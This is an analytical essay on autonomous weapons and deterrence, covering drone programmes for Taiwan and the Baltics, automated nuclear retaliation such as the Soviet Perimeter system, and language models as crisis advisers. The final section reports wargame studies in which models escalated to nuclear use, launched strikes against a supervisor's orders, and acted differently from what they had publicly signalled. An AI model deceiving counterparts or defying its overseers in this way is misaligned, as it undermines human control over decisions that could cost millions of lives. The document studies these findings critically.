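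A separate programme, Drone Dominance, has done better at buying small attack drones. It has $1.1 billion and aims to field more than 200,000 by 2027, while cutting the price of each from $5,000 to about $3,000 (dpa-AFX, *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*). Deliveries started slowly. By early June 2026 the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 of a planned 30,000, and only one of ten suppliers had completed its order. It planned to buy about 60,000 after a second competition in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). These drones are infantry weapons with a range of perhaps 20 kilometres, so they would help Taiwan only if they were on the island before the fighting began.

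### Taiwan's drones and China's

Domestic politics delayed Taiwan's own programme. Opposition parties cut drone money from a defence bill, and in June 2026 the cabinet proposed replacing it with a separate budget of NT$210 billion over six years. In August the legislature passed a law capping spending at NT$240 billion ($7.56 billion), according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that money is the only problem. Taiwan's manufacturers have to avoid Chinese parts, which makes their drones expensive. Taiwan's forces also lack enough training and a clear account of how drones, mines and missiles would together defeat a landing.

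China has no such trouble with parts, since its companies control about 90 percent of the world market for consumer drones. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) surveyed Chinese military and technical journals and found that China's armed forces are developing swarms for both an invasion and a blockade of Taiwan. A state-owned company had tested a launch vehicle for 48 drones by 2020 and tested one for up to 200 the following year. These tests show that China can launch many drones at once, but not how well the drones would find ships or cope with jamming.

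According to The Maritime Executive, a 2024 CNAS study that included a tabletop exercise on a war over Taiwan concluded that China was better placed than the United States to use its existing drones. China would be fighting close to home, while most American drones would have to cross an ocean.

### Showing what software can do

In the earlier example of denial, a 50 percent chance of success was too low to justify an attack. But if the defender has hidden his best weapons and the attacker therefore puts his chances at 70 percent, the attacker expects to gain 70 and lose 60, so he attacks.

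A defender can show its tanks to an enemy fairly easily, because the enemy can count them by satellite. Drone software is harder to show, since a drone that can recognise a landing craft through smoke looks the same as one that can't. Counting Replicator's vehicles would not have revealed the software failures in its exercises. This uncertainty can also make a weak force look strong, but a defender who relies on that is gambling that the enemy will not discover the weakness.

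A realistic demonstration would be more convincing, but it would also help the enemy. If Taiwan publicly sank a moving target ship under heavy jamming, Chinese engineers would study the drones' approach, their sensors and any signals they sent. They could then design decoys or change how ships look to a thermal camera. Ditter reports that Chinese researchers already search American defence publications for weaknesses in American drones.

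The Pentagon has published the scores from its drone competitions. The fibre-optic design won the first competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than 11 points ahead of the next entry. China can see from the scores that jamming alone will not be enough, which may help deterrence, but its engineers can also see that they should work on cutting cables.

A defender can reduce this problem by showing results while hiding methods, for example by letting foreign observers inspect a target that a drone has sunk but not the drone itself. It can also reveal last year's software if it is confident of replacing it quickly. Revealing how many drones it has is safer than revealing their code, so large stocks and working factories are probably the best public evidence of a drone force, but they are also the part that Taiwan and the United States have found hardest to deliver.

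The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* counts it as an advantage that autonomous weapons could make threats credible without a large mobilisation. It is doubtful that they would do so in a crisis. Rivals take mobilisation seriously largely because calling up reservists is expensive and everyone can see it.

### Robots as a tripwire

NATO keeps multinational forces in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania that are too small to stop a Russian invasion alone. They serve partly as a tripwire, because an attack would kill soldiers from several allied countries, whose governments would then find it hard to stay out of the war. In earlier wargames, Russian troops reached the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga within about 60 hours.

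Stijnman, a Dutch lieutenant colonel, argues in *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (2026) that drones have made this arrangement more dangerous. In Ukraine the time between spotting a target and hitting it has fallen from days to minutes, so Russia could destroy a visible garrison at the start of a war. NATO can see an attack coming too, but is much less willing to shoot first. Stijnman proposes scattered, hard-to-detect uncrewed systems with a limited number of troops.

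There is good reason to keep troops in a tripwire force, because people seem to react differently when a machine is destroyed. In one set of wargames, national security professionals showed more restraint when an adversary shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Such restraint is welcome in most crises, but it could weaken a tripwire force, which is meant to deter attack by making it hard for the defender to hold back.

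Soldiers may be a less reliable tripwire than this comparison suggests. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) notes that researchers had hardly tested whether attacks on stationed troops create public support for escalation, and that casualties during a war tend to reduce support for the war. Political Violence at a Glance's *Rethinking Reassurance* (2018) adds that an ally might trust armed drones more than troops, because a nervous president would have less reason to withdraw drones in a crisis. That is plausible, but even if the drones stay, their destruction may not bring another country into the war.

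In *Cheap fights, credible threats*, Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than theorists assumed. She argues that drones can show resolve because they are cheap enough for a country to keep using them for years. This supports threats of long punishment better than it supports a tripwire, which has to work in the first days. Showing resolve matters little for Taiwan's own drones, since nobody doubts that Taiwan has a stake in its own survival, but it becomes a problem when one country promises to fight for another and sends only machines.

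Drones on NATO's border therefore have to be useful as a defence in their own right. *The Melians’ revenge* (Hammes, 2019) proposed that the Baltic states defend themselves with cheap autonomous drones, missiles and improvised mines, backed by allied units. Germany is sending a brigade of up to 5,000 soldiers to Lithuania, and its defence ministry says tanks, aircraft and artillery are still necessary.

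An automated defence would also have to deal with drones that are not attacking. In May 2026 two suspected Ukrainian drones entered Latvia after Russian jamming sent them off course, and one exploded at an oil storage site, according to CEPA's *Turning Baltic Vulnerability into Strength*. A NATO fighter later shot down another stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia.

### The attacker can buy them too

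Kallenborn (2023), in *Drone Swarms and Amphibious Operations*, notes that swarms could help a landing force as well as the troops opposing it. An invading force could use them to search for Taiwan's missile launchers, use up its air defences and attack its drone crews. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, raise the familiar worry that war is easier to start when machines replace soldiers.

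Both points are weaker for Taiwan than for most places. China could bombard the island with drones, but it would have to land people to rule it, and the hellscape plan targets the ships carrying them. Distance also favours the defender near the shore. A $5,000 drone with a range of 20 kilometres can reach a landing craft from the beach, while China would need larger drones, or ships close enough to be hit, to reach the launch crews. On the Baltic border, by contrast, both armies could use the same cheap drones from the first hour, and the side that struck first would have the advantage.

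An arms race is already visible. Ditter finds that China's interest in swarms comes partly from fear of American progress, and American officials justify their purchases by pointing to how quickly adversaries are expanding. Hegseth has talked of going from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. If both sides keep pace, China's chance of a successful invasion may be about the same as before. Both will then have large stocks of weapons that work best if used before the other side can destroy them. They will also have more machines operating close together, which could clash by accident.

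## Automated nuclear retaliation

Taiwan wants drones so that an invasion would fail. Nuclear weapons mostly deter by threatening punishment instead, because no country can reliably stop a large missile attack. But if a hundred warheads were falling on American cities, firing back would not save anyone in those cities. It would kill millions of people who had no part in the attack, and it might bring a second salvo. A president might therefore decide not to retaliate, and an attacker who expects that has less to fear.

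In the attacker's calculation, the cost of retaliation (*C*) is enormous, but its probability (*r*) is uncertain for two reasons. The victim's leaders may be unwilling to retaliate, or they may be unable to because the first missiles killed them or cut their communications with their forces. A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, therefore requires both surviving missiles and someone who can still order their launch.

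### Commitment and chance

Schelling's best-known answer to unwillingness was commitment, which means giving up the choice in advance where the opponent can see it. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver notices in time. Governments make a milder commitment when they publicly promise to fight or give officers in the field the authority to launch. But as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, a person still has to decide to fire. A computer would not hesitate, and they quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

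His other answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Few people believe a government that promises to start a war that would destroy it too, but it can create a risk of such a war and let its opponent end the risk by giving way. If either side loses 5 by losing a dispute and each loses 1,000 in a nuclear war, starting the war on purpose would be absurd. But if standing firm carries a 1 percent chance of war, the expected loss from war is 10, so it is better to give way and lose 5. The same arithmetic applies to the side making the threat, so the winner tends to be whichever side cares more about the dispute or is readier to gamble.

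An automatic launch system could commit a country to retaliating, because it does not reconsider, and could add an element of chance, because it might malfunction. But it only works as a threat if the opponent believes that it exists and that its owner can't easily turn it off. A launch program is as hard to show an enemy as drone software is, and most leaders would want to be able to turn the system off.

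### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a system. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, first describes the normal launch procedure. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call between the political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which connected the launch circuits but did not launch any missiles. They would then wait, normally for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before deciding whether to retaliate.

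Those explosions might kill the people who were waiting. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was a backup for that case, and went into service in the 1980s. Accounts differ on details, but the main steps were roughly these:

1. In a crisis, the leadership sends the preliminary command, which also authorises a reserve command post to act if certain conditions hold. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, the activating message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
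2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions in radiation, ground tremors and air pressure.
3. If they find them, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links work and no more signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it assumes that someone is still in charge and shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
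5. If they use it, command rockets take off and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, radioing launch orders directly to the missiles and bypassing the local crews.

The timing in the third step comes from a Wired article quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Blair describes a test of the last step on 13 November 1984, in which a rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. The missile left its silo and flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual.

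The main dispute is about the fourth step. Blair, who interviewed people who had designed and operated the system, wrote that a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was automatic. Podvig says that a person still had to assess the situation and decide. His best evidence is a 1985 internal document, which he reproduced in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In the document, Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official responsible for the arms industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system had not received enough attention. Leaders would have activated the proposed system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Belyakov is unlikely to have complained if the Soviet Union already had such a system. Podvig seems to be right that the Soviet Union never operated an automatic mode, though he acknowledges that outsiders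 do not know how much discretion the officers had.

Perimeter therefore addressed the inability to retaliate much more than the unwillingness to do so. The duty officer in the bunker, who might have been 25 years old, would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, just as the leaders he had lost would have. Perimeter was also a poor commitment in Schelling's sense, because Moscow did not try to explain its command procedures to Washington.

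WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes two Soviet insiders who gave Wired a different reason for building Perimeter. They said it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who is certain that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait when a warning is unclear. This is the best argument for such a system, and it applies even if the enemy knows nothing about the system. But it holds only if the system itself waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

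The United States had a less automated equivalent. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

Perimeter's current state is uncertain. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, has said that it works and has been modernised, according to Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* and other sources. He did not say whether the modernisation included more automation. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that a ballistic missile attack is under way, which implies that Russia might launch before anything explodes. Podvig thinks this wording may be meant to make attackers less certain, and that the basic procedure probably has not changed.

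### The proposal for an American version

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that the United States was running out of time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched missile takes about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might arrive in six minutes. In that time, the warning system must detect the attack, the president must choose a response, and the order must reach the forces before the attack destroys communications.

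Under the proposal, the president would choose in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct it. Unlike Perimeter, the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming attack, so it would not necessarily wait for an explosion or the loss of the leadership.

They also discuss three alternatives: building forces that can survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains; striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming; and stationing missiles close to rivals to push them into arms control. They admit that all three are risky, and that AI is too. A program can learn the board game Go by playing millions of games, but it cannot practise real nuclear war. They nevertheless renewed the proposal in War on the Rocks in March 2024.

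In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the new Russian weapons change little. The Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres towards its target, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives more warning. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, cannot reach the bomber headquarters in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles have been able to threaten Washington for decades.

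Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, disagrees about gliding weapons. He says they steer around sensors and get much closer before detection, which leaves less than ten minutes for a decision. The two claims may apply to different sensors. A satellite can detect the large rocket that launches a glider, while a ground radar detects the glider late because it flies low. The president would then know early that something was coming, but not where it was going until much later.

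How much this matters depends on whether American forces could survive the attack. In an interview for *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), Michael Horowitz said that a country with a secure second strike can tolerate having less time because it can always retaliate later. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea for this purpose, though some former officials fear that AI will make them easier to find, which would weaken his argument. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means that a first strike has already landed. That is true, but a fast automatic response would not stop the first strike either, because the enemy's missiles would already be in the air. Launching quickly would save American land-based missiles from destruction but would not protect American cities, and the missiles might hit little of military value. In 1979 the White House aide William Odom argued against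 launching quickly on electronic warnings, partly because the missiles would strike "empty Soviet silos", according to the National Security Archive (2019).

O'Brien also doubts that a machine would have accurate information during a war. A Go program is given the exact position of every stone, but in a war the enemy would be attacking satellites and communications and feeding false data into the systems that still worked. Horowitz adds that engineers would have to train the software entirely on simulations, because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack.

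Less dangerous measures can ensure that someone is able to order retaliation. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, aerial refuelling for the president's aircraft, and a version of Britain's letters of last resort, in which the prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists. None of these makes an unwilling leader retaliate, but they don't depend on judging an attack correctly within six minutes.

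### Does automation make a threat more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a threat that was much less defensive than Perimeter. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the second, the system is on.

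Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support Britain joining such an attack. The table gives the effect of automation in each study.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 members of the UK public | About 1,060 members of the UK public | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
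| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up about 12 points | Up | No difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up about 13 points | Up | No significant difference |

In the first study, the share strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it in each version, perhaps because some thought Russia was bluffing. The researchers had also expected automation to make people feel more threatened, want more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly, but it had no significant effect on any of these.

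Schwartz and Horowitz theorize that automation makes a threat more believable, and that people back down because they believe it. Both effects appeared clearly only in the first study, where respondents read an explicit statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The other two studies left that statement out. In the second, people found the automated threat more believable but were not significantly less willing to defy it. In the third, MPs were less willing to defy the threat but did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two possible explanations for the MPs' responses that were not part of the original theory. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

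The MPs also read both versions, whereas each member of the public read only one. Having each MP read both yields more information from a small sample, but it makes the comparison obvious, and MPs may answer the two versions differently because they think they should. A survey also does not show what a cabinet would do after a week of crisis meetings.

The biggest limitation is that respondents did not have to wonder whether the system was real. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), by the same authors, gives reasons why a real adversary would: leaders rarely like to give up control, no state would hand over its source code as proof, and any state that could gain from automation could gain more safely by pretending to have it. The paper argues that a threat may work even if the target only thinks it might be true. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Their results support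 the modest conclusion that some people would be more cautious if they were sure the system was switched on.

### Weighing deterrence against accidents

Even if automation deters, it has to prevent more nuclear wars than it causes. Suppose the risk of a nuclear attack is 0.5 percent a year. An automated system cuts this to 0.3 percent but adds a 0.5 percent risk of a false launch. The chance of at least one nuclear disaster in 30 years is then

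Without automation: 1 − 0.995³⁰ = 14%

With automation: 1 − (0.997 × 0.995)³⁰ = 21%

In this example, automation prevents 40% of the attacks but still makes disaster about 50% more likely. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how reliable the machine would need to be.

| Case | Yearly risk of attack | Added yearly risk of false launch | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.5% | none | 14% |
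| Automation | 0.3% | 0.5% | 21% |
| Break-even | 0.3% | 0.2% | 14% |
| Very reliable automation | 0.3% | 0.05% | 10% |

To break even, the system can make no more than one false launch in 500 years on average. Engineers could not confirm this by observation, because 95 percent confidence would require about 1,500 years of operation without a false launch. They could run simulations much faster, but these would include only the failures that someone had thought of. A country with secure submarines would gain less deterrence from the system. If automation cut the annual risk of attack only from 0.5 to 0.45 percent, the break-even rate would fall to one false launch in 2,000 years.

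A system that waits for explosions is much safer than one that acts on warning. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that sensors wrongly report nuclear explosions, a 1 percent chance that the links to the leadership fail at the same time, and a 10 percent chance that the officer then fires by mistake. Multiplying these gives one false launch every 100,000 years on average. (Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.) But this calculation holds only if the failures are unrelated. A conventional attack on Moscow's command centres could both cut the links and cause false sensor reports, at a time when the officer already expected a nuclear war.

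### What people did in the false alarms

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens in three American command centres showed a massive Soviet nuclear strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. Bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an emergency command plane took off (Kimball, 2019). The cause was a training tape. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the display matched an all-out attack and appeared in too many places to be a local fault. Officers dismissed the warning after checking directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. A program that judged only by the pattern of the attack would have rated it very likely to be real, because the tape's makers had designed it to look like a real attack.

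People handled a false alarm less well the next year. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events from declassified documents. At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD, the command in Colorado that ran the warning system, said its sensors showed no attack, and the crews shut the engines down.

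Then 2,020 land-based missiles appeared on the display, and a few minutes later the Pentagon's screens showed 200 submarine missiles. At one point a display showed that 220 missiles had already hit the United States. Everyone on the conference call was reportedly convinced the data were wrong, but the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a more serious level, and a command plane took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, it happened again, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

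A 47-cent chip caused the error. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, and the chip inserted the digit 2 at random.

Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. The operators had satellite and radar data showing no attack, but they followed their checklists, which had no entry for a display that nobody trusted. A simple program that compared the display with the sensors could have ended the alarm much sooner. The country was protected because people took only steps they could reverse, a safeguard that an automatic launch would remove. According to Time, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that the automated parts of the system would sometimes mislead, but that nobody would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information.

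In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment. It seemed to be working, but the satellite's visual picture didn't confirm the launches, and Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Americans would not begin one with a handful of missiles, and that the satellite system, less than a year in service, was unreliable. Investigators later found that the system's software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

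Podvig thinks the danger was "somewhat exaggerated" in the common account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by not passing on the warning. The first alarm apparently went up the chain automatically, others would probably have recognised it as false, and the leaders would likely have done no more than send the preliminary command and wait for explosions. If he is right, the waiting protected the world at least as much as Petrov did. But Petrov's reasoning still shows what a person can add, because two of his three reasons came from knowledge of politics and strategy that was not in the satellite data. A programmer could write a rule to reject warnings of five-missile attacks, but the false warning from the 1979 tape would have passed it.

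Scepticism of this kind also weakens deterrence. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest correctly treated the order as a mistake. A general could find this reassuring, or worry that the same officers would ignore a real order. Chris McGuire, a former American official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Russia wanted automation because it trusted its people less than the United States trusts its own. Officers who might refuse an order make a false launch less likely, but they unavoidably make retaliation less certain too.

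### Promises of human control

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments later that year. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress called for human control in Section 1638 of its defence act for fiscal 2025, and in 2026 a Pentagon spokesman said the policy had not changed.

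Singer thinks the promise was easy for Biden and Xi to make because neither would have considered giving up such power. The failure of the 1985 Soviet proposal supports him. His argument is weaker for a leader who expects to be killed in the first strike, or who is losing a war and wants to make a more frightening threat.

The 2024 statement is also weak. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, says in the ChinaTalk discussion that he would not call it an agreement. Both governments published the same sentence, but it set up no inspections and did not define what counts as a decision. Even with inspections, it would be hard to tell whether software inside a command bunker would wait for an officer. A government could also keep its promise in peacetime and switch to automatic launch during a crisis.

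Russia, which has the Perimeter system, has made no such pledge. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would launch it.

Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding treaty that more nuclear states would join and write into their own laws. They concede that compliance may be impossible to verify, but think a formal promise would make the consequences of cheating more serious. They put more trust in second-strike forces that can survive an attack, since a government that can safely wait has less reason to automate retaliation.

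Even if governments fully keep such a promise, it may cover only the start of a war. McGuire expects that once nuclear weapons are in use, governments will delegate many later decisions, perhaps including further strikes. The 2024 statement also doesn't cover the warnings and advice leaders receive before deciding. A president with six minutes left could approve whatever response a program ranked first and still comply with the statement. In simulated crises, some language models have been quick to choose nuclear strikes.

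## Language models as advisers in a crisis

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to reply to whatever a user types. Hardly anyone wants such a program to launch missiles, but a president with six minutes to decide would depend heavily on the briefing, which a model could help prepare. Armed forces already use these models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites the Pentagon's December 2025 announcement of its GenAI.mil platform and a March 2026 Washington Post report that Anthropic's model Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran.

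### Influence without a trigger

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) expect models to help senior officials by summarising documents, predicting an adversary's moves and recommending actions. In their example, a staff officer at the American headquarters in Europe gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack.

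Summarising can change a decision without recommending anything. In the earlier case, a government expects to lose 10 by attacking and 300 if the other side strikes first. If its leaders put the chance of a first strike at 2 percent, they expect to lose 6 by waiting, so they wait. But if a model condenses 400 intelligence reports into one page and leaves out the report that the enemy's tanks have no fuel, the leaders might put the chance at 10 percent. They would then expect to lose 30 by waiting, and attacking would look better. Elbaum and Panter warn that models invent and omit facts, and cannot detect when relevant context is missing.

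A prediction affects the same estimate more directly. A ranked list of options works differently, because a leader in a hurry may look only at the top two or three and never learn what the model left out. The size of these effects depends on how much people trust the model. The main experiments have tested recommendations, and one has also tested predictions. Summaries, probably the most common use, have been studied much less.

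### The first wargames

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five language models by putting each in control of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports in a brief that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model without further training on human ratings of its answers, was the worst.

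The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted with the details of the scenario. The game did not offer nuclear weapons, so nobody used them, an early sign of how much the available options affect the result.

Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that better reasoning did not eliminate this behaviour, and that models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

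### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026) ran much longer games in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

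At the start of each turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then publicly signalled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see the other's move. Each could see what its opponent had signalled and done over the previous five turns, so a model that bluffed might make its opponent less likely to believe it later.

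Because the game separated signals from actions, it showed that Claude kept to its signals less often as the stakes rose. When the stakes were low, Claude did roughly what it had signalled 84 percent of the time. Between a nuclear test and a first tactical strike, it went further than it had signalled in 70 percent of its moves. Its opponents did not adjust, although the evidence was in their records. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, and it sometimes went further than it had signalled at both low and high stakes.

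The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The game gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. The table shows how often each model reached the main nuclear levels. Each model played a side 14 times, so 7 percent represents a single game.

| Highest level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
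| 125 or more: says it is considering nuclear weapons | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or more: tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or more: threatens major cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000: attacks the capital and population centres | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 percent of games, and this figure made the headlines. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that even the most aggressive model chose actions at that level or above at most 11 percent of the time. Both figures can be right, because a game contains many choices. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice carried an independent 5 percent chance of nuclear use (an invented figure), the chance of at least one use per game would be

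1 − 0.95³¹ = 80%

The lower figure is a better guide to the advice an official would get from asking a model once, while the higher one is more relevant to a crisis in which both governments keep asking.

The 95 percent may also include some games in which a model only made threats. Threatening cities ranks above a tactical strike on the ladder, so a model that made this threat without firing anything still counts as having passed 450. Payne mentions only three such threats before anyone had used a weapon, so excluding those games would probably change the figure only slightly.

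Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model picked any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Models that were losing at most reduced their level of violence.

Threats did not work well either. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. For actions at 450 or above, he gives the rate as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another.

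The forecasts were fairly good on average. Claude's came within 50 points of the opponent's move 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini. But between 6 and 11 percent of forecasts were at least 200 points too low, and those errors matter most in a crisis. The opponents were other language models, so the scores do not measure how well a model would predict a human government.

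### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline at turn 12, 15 or 20. If neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. Six of these games ended in an outright win well before the deadline.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Record against other models | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
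| Sides on which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest level per game | 175 | 900 |

Claude showed the opposite pattern, winning all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. In one of those defeats, it was about one point short of outright victory with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

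Another game was a contest for mineral rights that expired on turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a tactical strike and won.

Payne suspects that training on human ratings gives GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which enough pressure can overcome, but he acknowledges that he cannot confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation, because the other side cannot retaliate after the last turn. A model that is certain to lose if it holds back therefore does better with a strike that has any chance of winning. That choice could be correct in the game and still be terrible advice for a real president, whose country would have to live with the consequences.

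The deadline games had different stories from the open-ended ones. In one, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another, defeat meant the end of the regime. Payne says he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. But real crises involve both ultimatums and frightening intelligence, and a staff officer would type both into the prompt. A model that was calm in tests without them may not stay calm in a real crisis.

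### What the rules rewarded

Payne's appendices show that the game strongly favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless the other side conceded at least as much. The game did not reward either side for a compromise like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis, in which Soviet missiles left Cuba and American ones left Turkey. Nuclear strikes weakened both armies, but deaths did not affect who won. Threats against cities shifted much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, after which they had their full effect.

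The instructions also favoured escalation. In the test of alliance leadership, the prompt said that backing down would be "interpreted as strategic weakness". A commenter on nick238's thread *Shall we play a game?* quotes a line from the game's code that calls nuclear options potentially "important strategic tools".

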